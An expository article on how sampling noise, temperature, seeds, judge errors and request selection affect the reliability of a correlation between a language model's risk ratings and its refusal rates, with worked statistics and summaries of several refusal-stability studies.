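# Sampling noise and reliability when correlating a language model's ratings with its refusal rates

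## What is being correlated, and where the randomness comes from

Companies train language models to decline some requests. The models can also answer questions about those requests, such as how much harm it would do to grant one. To find out whether a model's stated judgement is related to its behaviour, researchers can collect risk ratings and refusals for a few hundred requests and correlate them. A strong correlation suggests that the ratings are a fair guide to what the model does. A weak one suggests that they are a poor guide, but it may also result from noisy measurement. Both ratings and refusals vary randomly when they are measured again, and this variation pulls the correlation toward zero even if the underlying relationship is strong.

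### The study, step by step

The researcher starts with a list of requests, each being one thing a user asks of the model. For each request, the researcher opens a new conversation, presents the request as text to assess, and asks the model to rate the benefit and the risk of answering it, say from 1 to 10. The wording of this question is the rating prompt. The model gives both ratings in one context, which is all the text available to it as it writes, so the context includes the first rating when the model writes the second.

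Next the researcher sends the request itself, as a user would, in a fresh context without the rating. Each answer is a response sample. The researcher draws as many samples per request as the budget allows, each in its own fresh context. Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model's earlier replies become part of the context and push its later ones toward agreement with them. A model that has just written "risk: 9" and then refuses may be refusing only to stay consistent with its rating.

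A judge, which can be a person, a set of rules or another language model, then gives each response sample a refusal label, either refuse or comply. A request's refusal rate is the share of its response samples labeled refuse. A study with only these two labels has to decide beforehand which one partial answers get. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used a language model to sort responses into three categories: refusals, partial answers and compliance.

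The final step is to compute the correlation across requests. Each request contributes one point, its rating paired with its refusal rate, so 200 requests give 200 points no matter how many responses are sampled for each. Lin lists treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 independent participants as an error that makes results look more precise than they are.

### Tokens, temperature and seeds

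A language model generates text in tokens, chunks that average about four characters in English according to *Advanced usage*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. One unlikely draw near the start can change the whole answer.

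Before each draw, the software divides every token's score by a number called the temperature. A low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely, and a high one evens out the probabilities. Suppose that the answer to some request can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and that this first word determines whether the model complies. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.40 at temperature 1, it has 0.31 at temperature 0.5 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the model never refuses this request and always refuses one for which "Sorry" has a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1.

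A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. Reusing the same seed with everything else unchanged should reproduce the same draws. Providers of hosted models do not promise this. OpenAI, for example, describes outputs under a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic". *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface offers no seed for GPT-5.2. The study instead measured run-to-run variation by sending each prompt in a subsample five times at temperature 1.

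Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt across 1,000 runs at temperature 0. The answers differed because the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of that batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding errors, which can determine the next token when two are nearly tied. When the company used routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Even without those routines, the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, so the problem may often not affect refusals that are settled in the opening words, unless a near tie occurs there.

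### The correlation the study is after

A request's ratings vary around its expected rating, which is the mean rating the model would give over endless repeats of the same rating prompt. Its refusal labels depend on its refusal probability, the chance that the model refuses the request under a fixed setup. The study's target is the correlation between expected rating and refusal probability across requests.

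The correlation between the observed numbers depends on how many responses were sampled. If two teams studied the same model with the same requests, and one sampled a single response per request while the other sampled fifty, the first team would tend to report a weaker correlation. A claim about the model must therefore concern a quantity that doesn't change with the number of samples.

If a rating is a single token and the model does no written reasoning first, the researcher can calculate the mean rating exactly from the probabilities of the possible answers, without sampling. Miller (2024) recommends this for tests of that form in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Refusal probabilities can seldom be calculated this way, because the judge labels a whole response and no single token determines the label.

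### Target, noise and reliability

The measurement model is one line:

observed value = target value + noise

For a rating, the target value is the expected rating, and the noise is whatever one particular draw added or took away. For a refusal label, count a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0. A request with a refusal probability of 0.8 has a target value of 0.8, while its label can only be 1 or 0, so the noise is either +0.2 or −0.8. Weighted by how often each happens, the two average to zero. (This takes for granted a judge that labels correctly. A judge that always misreads a certain kind of answer shifts the target itself.)

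Reliability compares two spreads. The target variance is the variance of the target values across requests. The noise variance is the variance of the noise, averaged over requests. Then

reliability = target variance / (target variance + noise variance)

The denominator is the total variance of the observed values, so reliability is the share of a measure's variance across requests that would reappear if the researcher repeated the measurement. A reliability of 1 means every request would get the same value again, and 0 means all the differences between requests are due to chance.

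Miller applies the formula to yes-or-no data in an example where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The target variance is then 1/12, and the noise variance of a single right-or-wrong score averages 1/6. If refusal probabilities are spread the same way, the reliability of a single refusal label is 1/12 divided by (1/12 + 1/6), or one third.

Reliability also depends on which requests are on the list. If the model refuses every request between 97 and 99 percent of the time, the labels rarely change, but their reliability is close to zero. This is because the requests barely differ in refusal probability, so almost all the variance in the labels comes from chance.

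A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the noise in the ratings is independent of the noise in the refusal labels, it adds nothing to the covariance on average, because a rating that is a point too high by chance goes with no more refusals than usual. But the noise increases the standard deviation of each measure, which shrinks the correlation. Statisticians call this attenuation. According to Lin, if one measure has a reliability of 0.40 and the other is measured perfectly, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63.

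### Which conditions count as noise

"Endless repeats" doesn't specify what changes from one repeat to the next. If a condition varies between repeats, it is a replicate, and the researcher averages over it as noise. A condition held constant is a fixed setting. It is part of the definition of the target, so the researcher states it with the result, and each of its values defines a separate question.

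*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), which examines when researchers can correct or compare measurements taken from models, gives a rule for sorting conditions before the analysis begins. A condition is a replicate if the reported result does not name its value and any value could replace any other. When in doubt, Li and Ni treat the condition as fixed, because averaging two settings that disagree can hide the finding, while separating two that agree only loses some precision. On a set of science questions, for example, one small model trailed another by 3.8 points when the prompt held no solved examples and led by 16.6 when it held two. Averaging the two results gives a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Averaging within a design reduces the variation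 from repetitions and prompt variants, but not the variation from temperature and choice of model, and a study should report how much its result changes with those two.

Runs with different seeds are clearly replicates, because researchers don't want to know how a model behaves at one particular seed. If the provider doesn't let users set a seed, repeated calls serve the same purpose.

Temperature is a fixed setting. The model's refusal probability at temperature 0.2 differs from its probability at temperature 1, and each describes the model at that setting. Some providers don't let users choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error for any temperature other than the default. For these models, the settings to report include the effort level and whether the model reasons before it answers. The guide also describes an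 option that passes refused requests to another model, and when it is on, the refusal probability describes the two models together.

Whether the wording of the rating prompt is fixed or a replicate depends on the claim. An expected rating is defined for one rating prompt, so a study that prints its prompt and limits its claim to that prompt treats the wording as fixed. If the claim is about how risky the model rates these requests, without reference to a particular wording, then the wording is a replicate. The study then needs several versions of the prompt, and running one version many times is not a substitute. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a scorer with no sampling noise, which always gives the same score under a given wording of its instructions. When the calculation included three wordings, a coefficient in the same family as reliability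 averaged 0.865, compared with 1 for a scorer unaffected by wording.

The date of the run matters because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* mentions updates to the serving configuration that may come a few times a year, which users can notice through the system fingerprint, a code the interface returns. Lin warns of larger changes, silent updates to the model between two rounds of data collection. Versions before and after such an update are not interchangeable draws from any population, so the date and the model version should be treated as fixed settings. The ratings and the response samples should come from the same few days, because otherwise the study may correlate one model's ratings with another model's refusals.

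### Why pooled temperatures answer a different question

Pooling response samples drawn at several temperatures can hide differences between requests and distort the reliability estimate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that at temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 a model refuses request A with probability 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and request B with probability 0.30 throughout. With equal numbers of samples at each temperature, both requests have an expected refusal rate of 0.30, so a correlation built on the pooled rates treats them as alike. But the model refuses B three times as often as A at temperature 0.3, and refuses A more often than B at 1.0. The pooled rates describe a model that picks one of the three temperatures at random before each answer, and few people use a model that way. A reliability calculation that treats all of A's samples as repeats of the same measurement will also count the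 gap between 0.10 and 0.50 as noise, although the gap would return in every repetition of the study.

Temperature affects probabilities differently for different prompts, at least when the task is to solve a problem. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models. For some questions the chance of a correct answer was highest at temperature 0 and fell from there. For others it started at zero, rose to a peak and then fell, and the temperature of the peak varied by question. Refusals need not become less likely at high temperatures as correct answers do, so their curves may have different shapes. But the probability of a refusal should still depend on the prompt and the temperature together.

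Lowering the temperature to remove the noise has the same problem, and Miller advises against it. In his example, a model answers true or false with a single token, and its probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, each probability rounds to 0 or 1, which removes the noise but triples the variance of the probabilities themselves, from 1/12 to 1/4. For refusals, this rounding would make a request the model refuses 51 percent of the time indistinguishable from one it refuses 99 percent of the time. The correlation between the probabilities at the two temperatures works out to 0.87, so even perfect measurement at temperature 0 would capture a different variable. Rounding can also change the mean. If the probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, their mean is 2/3 before rounding and 3/4 after.

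A study can still cover several temperatures if it analyzes each one separately. Larsen found that 18 to 28 percent of harmful prompts changed label at least once across 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and also calculated stability within each temperature, where only the seed varied.

### An invented study of 200 requests

Take a study with the figures below. All of them are illustrative, and no one measured them.

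| Feature of the invented study | Value |
|---|---|
| Requests | 200 |
| Request templates | 20, with 10 requests from each |
| True correlation between risk rating and refusal probability | 0.70 |
| Reliability of one rating | 0.80 |
| Reliability of one refusal label | 0.50 |

A request template is a sentence in which the researcher changes a few words to make several requests, such as "Explain how to get into a locked ___" with "car", "phone" or "filing cabinet" in the blank. The model version, the temperature and the rating prompt stay fixed for the whole study, and the random draws are the replicates.

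The true correlation of 0.70 is between a request's expected risk rating and its refusal probability. The model tends to refuse requests it rates as risky, with plenty of exceptions. Noise makes up one fifth of the variance in single risk ratings and half of the variance in single refusal labels, giving the labels a reliability of 0.50. Evenly spread refusal probabilities would give a reliability of one third, so more of the requests in this study lie near the extremes, where the model almost always refuses or almost always complies.

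## How much refusals vary when the same request is repeated

The invented study assumes that noise makes up half of the variance in single refusal labels. For a real model, researchers can measure the variation by sending the same request many times, each in a fresh context, and counting how often the label changes. The most detailed counts come from small, downloadable models, because repeated runs take little compute and the researcher controls the seed and temperature.

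### Twenty responses to each of 876 requests

Larsen tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). The 876 harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections for safety testing. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature, giving 70,080 responses in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the responses.

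For 18.4 percent of requests, Gemma's 20 responses received more than one label. For the other three models, the figure was 26.3 to 27.7 percent. Some of this variation comes from differences in temperature, so the table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed among the five responses at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
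| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

These flip rates depend on the number of samples. A request that the model refuses 95 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance of showing both labels in five samples, and a 64 percent chance in twenty. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable. A flip rate also counts this request the same as one the model refuses half the time, although the label of the second is far noisier. (The variance of a single label is the refusal probability times the compliance probability, so 0.05 for the first request and 0.25 for the second.)

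Larsen also checked how often a single response received the same label as the majority of five, using only Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The labels matched 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), 95.1 percent at 0.3, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single response is one of the five that make up the majority.

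These figures are also averages over a list on which most requests never change label. The variation is concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book. Larsen found 112 of these by keyword, and on average only 57 percent of a request's 20 responses had its most common label. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. 89 percent of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22 percent of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that labels vary most where it is unclear whether a request is harmful. That is plausible, but the keyword categories are rough and the analysis was exploratory.

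This means the amount of noise in a correlation study depends heavily on which requests it includes. Larsen's list contains only harmful requests, and the models refused between 78.5 and 92.5 percent of the time. A researcher comparing risk ratings with refusals would normally include harmless requests too. Models would comply with many of those every time, which would lower the flip rate and widen the spread of refusal probabilities. We therefore can't use Larsen's flip rates to judge whether the 0.50 in the invented study is too high or too low.

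Some of the flips were between a refusal and a partial answer, or between a partial answer and compliance. Larsen therefore repeated the analysis with two labels instead of three. Averaged over the four models, 24.9 percent of requests flipped with three labels, 17.8 percent when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4 percent when they counted as refusals. Because this choice can change the flip rate by more than half, researchers should decide how to label partial answers before looking at the data.

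### Flips that come from the judge

The judge can give identical responses different labels. Larsen tested for this using byte-identical responses, so that any difference in labels had to come from the judge. At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical responses to 643 of the 876 requests, and the judge labeled them inconsistently for one of those requests. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 154 requests, and the judge was inconsistent on 9 of them.

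Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature 0, so the judge caused at least one in nine of them. The share could be much higher, because the test leaves out every request whose responses differed by even one character. If the judge were equally inconsistent on those requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips, though this can't be confirmed from the data. The judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0, which probably made it less consistent.

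The two judges gave the same label to 89.1 percent of about 35,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In their most common disagreement, the Llama judge labeled a response a refusal and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled it a partial answer. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two tested models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Larsen warns that this drop does not measure how much of the noise comes from the judge, because judges tend to disagree about borderline responses, and removing those also removes real variation in the model's behavior.

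Random errors by the judge affect the correlation in the same way as random changes in the response, since both make labels less repeatable. A researcher can easily measure the judge's contribution by having it label the same responses twice. Relabeling won't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time, because they don't change the label between runs.

### A hundred responses per request

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer requests and sampled each one more often. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 requests, five from each of 18 risk categories. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by sampling three responses per request at temperature 0, then sampled 100 responses per request at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

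Broadwater counts a response as a failure if it is harmful, incoherent or lacks an explicit refusal of a harmful request. In the deeper test at temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8 percent. Their safety scores in the ordinary test had been almost equal, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that comparisons between models change under repeated sampling. But GPT-OSS was safer than Gemma in both tests, by a wider margin in the deeper one, and these are the only two models with exact figures in both.

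More sampling can't explain the wider margin if both sets of figures are plain averages, because an average over 100 responses varies less than an average over three but has the same expected value. Scoring the deeper test's responses by the ordinary test's rules gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the reported scores. With 270 responses per model in the ordinary test, chance would typically move a score by less than 0.02. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the judging or the way Broadwater combined the scores.

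Temperature made little difference to the failure rates of three of the models. The exception was GPT-OSS, whose failure rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to about 3 percent at 0.8. At temperature 0, 6.1 percent of its responses were incoherent and only 1.7 percent failed in other ways, so most of the drop must come from fewer incoherent responses. The drop therefore provides little evidence about whether the model refuses more often at higher temperatures.

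A failure rate averaged over requests also doesn't show that a model's responses vary. A model that always fails on the same 5 requests out of 100 has a 5 percent failure rate with no randomness. The share of requests with no failures is better evidence of variation, and it was lower in the deeper test for all four models. Any other differences between the two tests may have affected this comparison too. Broadwater's most useful finding for planning a study may be that the estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per request.

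### Larger and newer models

Both papers are preprints by independent authors, and most of the models they tested are small. Evidence on frontier models, the most capable ones available, is more limited. The broadest recent count comes from the screening stage of a study on another subject, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). Jordan sent 7,664 requests from ten public collections once each to six hosted models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the requests were harmless, though many of these were written to look unsafe.

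Jordan then sampled four new responses for each request a model had refused, leaving out the most harmful group of requests. This gave 18,072 responses across about 4,500 model-request pairs. A pair counted as mixed if two judges agreed on at least three of the four labels and the agreed labels included both a refusal and something else. Between 9 and 144 requests per model met this test. Jordan used 399 mixed pairs in the next stage, about 9 percent of the resampled pairs.

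This count probably misses many requests with uncertain outcomes. If a model refuses a request 90 percent of the time, four new responses will include both outcomes only about a third of the time. Jordan also didn't repeat requests that the model answered the first time, and it would have refused some of those on another try. The count does show that current hosted models still give mixed outcomes, but it can't be compared directly with Larsen's flip rates.

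The provider of a hosted model may also run a separate classifier that blocks some requests or replies. Jordan logged these blocks apart from refusals that the model wrote itself. A researcher correlating ratings with refusals should do the same, because the ratings come only from the model. Counting the classifier's blocks as refusals would compare those ratings with the combined behavior of the model and the classifier.

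In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven downloadable models with up to 27 billion parameters, some of them released in 2026. They recorded how each model answered 2,650 requests at temperature 0, then drew ten responses to each request at temperature 2.0, far higher than any temperature Larsen used. When a model refused a request at temperature 0, 84 to 98 percent of its responses at temperature 2.0 were also refusals, depending on the model and the collection of requests. But for 14.5 to 38.2 percent of those refused requests, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and not a refusal. The largest model had the lowest rate of repeated refusals, 84 percent, so greater size doesn't necessarily make refusals more stable.

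### Why a benchmark average can stay steady

Despite this variation, benchmarks with one response per request can still measure overall refusal rates precisely. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) drew one response to each of 440 unsafe requests, mostly at temperature 0.7, from 56 models that companies have since largely replaced. The share of requests that a model fulfilled ranged from under 10 percent for Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 to more than half for the Mistral models.

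These rates would barely change if someone ran the benchmark again under the same conditions. In the noisiest case, a model would refuse each request with a probability of one half, and the standard deviation of its overall refusal rate between runs would be 0.5 divided by the square root of 440, or 2.4 percentage points. Hundreds of labels could change between two runs, but about as many would change from refusal to compliance as from compliance to refusal. A second run would be very unlikely to reverse the order of two models with rates of 10 and 50 percent.

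This depends on averaging over many requests. Xie and colleagues also report rates for 44 categories with ten requests each, and the same calculation for one category gives a standard deviation of up to 16 percentage points. A correlation across requests involves no such averaging, because each request is a separate data point. If one request is refused by chance and another is answered by chance, the overall refusal rate doesn't change, but both data points are wrong. These errors don't cancel in the correlation, and they make the relationship between ratings and refusals look weaker than it is.

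In the invented study, half of the variance in the yes-or-no labels is noise. The variance of such a label can't exceed 0.25, so the noise variance is at most 0.125. With one response per request, the refusal rate over all 200 requests would therefore vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points, even if 50 of the 200 labels changed. But the true correlation of 0.70 would shrink to about 0.49, even if the ratings contained no noise. Adding more requests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on 0.49. To bring it closer to 0.70, the researcher needs more responses per request or a correction for the noise.

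Comparisons between results like these also depend on how each study defines refusal. Xie and colleagues count any response without substantial help as a refusal, even if it never declines. Broadwater would count the same response as a failure because it lacks an explicit refusal. A model that often gives vague answers to harmful requests would therefore look cautious in the first study and unsafe in the second, even if its responses never varied.

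### Variation from token sampling

In a model that answers without reasoning first, the opening words usually determine whether it refuses. When Howard and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B a set of harmful requests at temperature 0, 87 of its 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2.0, on requests the model had refused at temperature 0, 43 percent of responses differed from the original opening within the first four tokens. About half of these did not match any known refusal opening, and the rest still refused, but with different wording.

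In all seven models, Howard and colleagues could predict almost perfectly from the model's internal state, before it wrote anything, whether its response at temperature 0 would be a refusal. This fits with Larsen's finding that most requests get the same label every time. For those requests, the probability of refusing is close to 0 or 1, so random sampling rarely changes the outcome. Sampling matters most for requests where refusal and compliance are both fairly likely.

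### Variation from the reasoning text

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so chance can affect the outcome at more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested how much refusal depends on this reasoning. For each of 2,446 requests, they had four downloadable models write five reasoning texts and then drew five answers from each text, all at temperature 0.6. A judge scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

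The study compared the spread of all 25 scores for a request with the spread among the five answers that followed the same reasoning text. With the reasoning text held fixed, the average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. Once GPT-OSS had written its reasoning, it almost always gave the same kind of answer. The spread would not have fallen if the models had decided how to answer before they began to reason.

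Part of this drop would occur even if the reasoning had no effect, because standard deviations tend to be smaller in small groups. If 24 of the 25 answers are refusals and one is full compliance, the standard deviation is 0.20 across all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within the groups of five. This effect could account for much of the drop in the Llama model, but not for the far larger drop in GPT-OSS.

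Individual requests provide stronger evidence. In all four models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found some requests where the answers split roughly evenly between refusal and compliance, but answers that followed the same reasoning text nearly always agreed. This would be extremely unlikely if the reasoning text had no effect on the answer. Whether the model refuses these requests therefore depends on which reasoning it happens to write.

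To estimate a reasoning model's refusal probability, a researcher should therefore have the model generate new reasoning for every response sample. Reusing one reasoning text for many answers would save money, but the answers would match too often. The refusal rate would then look precise, although it would describe only one of the many reasoning texts the model might have written.

### Variation at temperature 0

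The labels for Larsen's models also changed at temperature 0. The judge caused some of these changes, but the responses also differed. Thinking Machines showed that a model's text can depend on how many requests the server processes together. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar) measured how often this changes whether a model refuses.

In the initial test, changing how the server grouped requests into batches changed 0.51 percent of safety labels. On closer review, only 17 of 63 apparent flips were real changes in behavior, which lowered the rate to 0.16 percent. Kadadekar also retested 55 suspected flips. With the standard routines, 22 flipped again. None did with routines that give the same result for any batch size, so batch size does cause flips, though rarely.

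Larsen's rates of 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0 are much higher, but they aren't directly comparable because Larsen counted any change among five responses, used three labels and didn't review the flips by hand. Larsen and Kadadekar both found that models with less stable text tend to have less stable labels. In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses far less often than Llama and had nearly twice as many flips at temperature 0. In another of Kadadekar's tests, which covered 15 models, instability in the output was the best indicator of how easily a model's labels flipped.

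### When the temperature can't be changed

Some models, such as Claude Opus 5, accept only the default temperature, so they can't be run at temperature 0. For these models, the only way to reduce the noise in a refusal rate is to draw more responses. Jordan ran every model at its provider's default settings, which are also what ordinary users encounter.

Larsen recommends drawing one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That advice is meant for finding the majority label, and in the Llama test three responses at temperature 1.0 matched the majority of five 94.8 percent of the time. Estimating a refusal probability takes more responses. If a model refuses a request 80 percent of the time, three responses will all be refusals about half the time, so three refusals aren't enough to distinguish that request from one it refuses 99 percent of the time.

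## The reliability of a refusal rate and what a single yes-or-no label loses

A few response samples give only a rough estimate of the probability that a model refuses a request, but rough estimates can be good enough for a correlation if that probability varies enough across requests. Five samples per request may be enough for a list on which the model refuses some requests almost always and others almost never, but too few for a list on which it refuses most requests about half the time. Reliability measures how much of the variation in observed refusal rates comes from real differences between requests rather than from sampling noise.

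### How reliability grows with the number of samples

Let p be a request's refusal probability and n the number of response samples. Each refusal label works like a coin toss that comes up "refuse" with probability p, so the variance of one label around p is p(1 − p). The refusal rate averages n independent labels, which divides that variance by n. Write E for an average over all the requests on the list and Var(p) for the variance of the refusal probabilities across them. The target variance is then Var(p), the noise variance is E(p(1 − p))/n, and

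reliability of a refusal rate = Var(p) / [Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/n]

Multiplying the top and bottom by n/Var(p) turns this into n/(n + M), where M = E(p(1 − p))/Var(p) is the noise variance of a single label relative to the target variance. Reliability reaches one half when the number of samples, n, equals M.

Keats and Lord (1962), in *A Theoretical Distribution for Mental Test Scores*, derived the same formula for tests of ability. In their version, an examinee corresponds to the request, a test item corresponds to the response sample, and p is the examinee's chance of answering an item correctly. They also showed that the correlation between the observed score and p is the square root of the reliability. For a refusal rate with a reliability of 0.50, that correlation is 0.71.

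The coin-toss assumption is only approximate for tests, because some items are harder than others. It suits response samples better, because repeated draws from the same model under the same setup all have the same refusal probability. This requires each draw to have a fresh context and, in a reasoning model, newly written reasoning.

### Why the shape of the distribution matters

The beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, conveniently describes how refusal probabilities spread between 0 and 1. When both parameters are below 1, most requests have refusal probabilities near 0 or 1, and when both are above 1, most have probabilities in the middle. When both equal 1, the distribution is flat.

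The mean of a beta distribution is m = a/(a + b), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). A single label is either 0 or 1, so its total variance is m(1 − m). Subtracting Var(p) leaves a noise variance of m(1 − m)(a + b)/(a + b + 1), which is a + b times as large as Var(p). M therefore equals a + b, and

reliability = n / (n + a + b)

The refusal probabilities in the invented study follow Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives a single label the reliability of 0.50 assumed so far. The table compares this distribution with two others, using illustrative figures.

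| Distribution of refusal probabilities | Requests below 0.1 or above 0.9 | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), most requests near the ends | 41% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 20% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Beta(2, 2), most requests in the middle | 6% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

In all three cases the model refuses half the time overall, so the researcher cannot tell from that rate how reliable a single label is. With Beta(2, 2), the researcher needs 20 samples per request to reach the reliability that five samples give in the invented study.

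A single test item is usually much less reliable than any of these labels, because people who take the same test rarely differ in ability as much as harmless and dangerous requests differ in how often a model refuses them. The largest data set that Keats and Lord analyzed came from a 50-item test taken by 388,071 people, with a reliability of 0.78. That makes M about 14 and the reliability of a single item about 0.07.

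The refusal rate of a single request can be imprecise even when reliability across the list is high. For 100 children who took a 20-item test, Keats and Lord calculated with 95 percent confidence that a child with 10 correct answers had a true chance of success between 0.30 and 0.70. A request refused in 10 of 20 samples in the invented study would have nearly the same range, even though the reliability at 20 samples is 0.95. The refusal rates are precise enough to use in a correlation across 200 requests, but not to show that the model refuses one borderline request more often than another.

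### High agreement with low reliability

Studies of refusals often report agreement, the percentage of cases in which two labels match. Agreement can be high while reliability is low. Suppose that 95 percent of all responses are refusals and that two samples of the same request get the same label 95 percent of the time. The reliability of a single label follows in four steps:

1. Two labels for one request differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This averages 0.05 over the list, so E(p(1 − p)) is 0.025.
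2. The total variance of a single label is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.
3. Var(p) is what remains after subtracting the noise, 0.0475 − 0.025 = 0.0225.
4. Reliability is 0.0225/0.0475, or about 0.47.

These figures fit a list of 200 requests in which the model always refuses 180 and refuses the other 20 half the time. In one run it complies with about 10 requests. In a second run it complies with about five of those and about five others. On average 190 of the 200 labels match, but the model now refuses half of the requests it answered the first time. A correlation with these labels depends entirely on which few requests the model answered, because the labels record no other difference between requests.

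The 95 percent agreement here is high mainly because refusals are so common. Two labels chosen at random from different requests would match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of the time. Reliability is the agreement above this chance level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.47. With the same 95 percent agreement, reliability would be 0.90 if the model refused half the time and about 0.01 if it refused 97.4 percent of the time.

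Kappa, a common statistic for comparing judges, adjusts for chance in this way. Larsen reports that the two judges who agreed on 89.1 percent of responses had a kappa of only 0.62, because they would have agreed on about 71 percent by chance. The 90 to 99 percent match between one response and the majority of five should also be compared with chance agreement. About 83 percent of the responses in that analysis were refusals, so marking every request "refuse" without drawing a sample would have matched the majority roughly that often.

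### Lists that the model nearly always refuses

A list of requests that the model nearly always refuses weakens the correlation in two ways. The labels become less reliable, as in the example above, and the true correlation becomes smaller, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

Suppose the researcher in the invented study replaced the original list, where Var(p) is 0.125, with one on which the model refuses 95 percent of the time and Var(p) is 0.0225. On the original list, the true correlation of 0.70 means that refusal probability accounts for 49 percent of the variance in expected ratings and other influences account for 51 percent. Suppose also that expected ratings rise with refusal probability along the same straight line on both lists, with the same scatter around it. Because Var(p) is only 18 percent as large on the new list, the part of the rating variance tied to refusals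 shrinks from 49 percent to 8.8 percent of the original total, while the part due to other influences stays at 51 percent. The true correlation falls to the square root of 0.088/0.598, or 0.38.

With one label per request, noise lowers the correlation further, to 0.38 times the square root of 0.47, or 0.26. Drawing more samples per request would bring it back toward 0.38, but not beyond it to 0.70. The 0.38 is correct for that list, but the list contains hardly any requests the model answers, so the correlation is little help in judging whether the ratings separate those requests from the ones it refuses.

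Adding harmless and borderline requests widens the range of refusal rates, but a researcher can overdo this. If a list contained only requests for bomb instructions and bread recipes, the correlation could be close to 1 even if the ratings didn't distinguish between harmful requests at all. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret without a histogram of the refusal rates.

### What a majority label loses

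Many studies draw several samples per request and reduce them to one label, such as marking a request as refused if more than half of its responses were refusals. Larsen treats these majority labels as the ground truth for judging smaller samples. A majority label removes some of the sampling noise, but it also discards the difference between a request the model refuses 55 percent of the time and one it always refuses. The table shows how strongly the refusal rate and the majority label each correlate with p when p follows a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution.

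| Samples per request | Refusal rate | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.90 |

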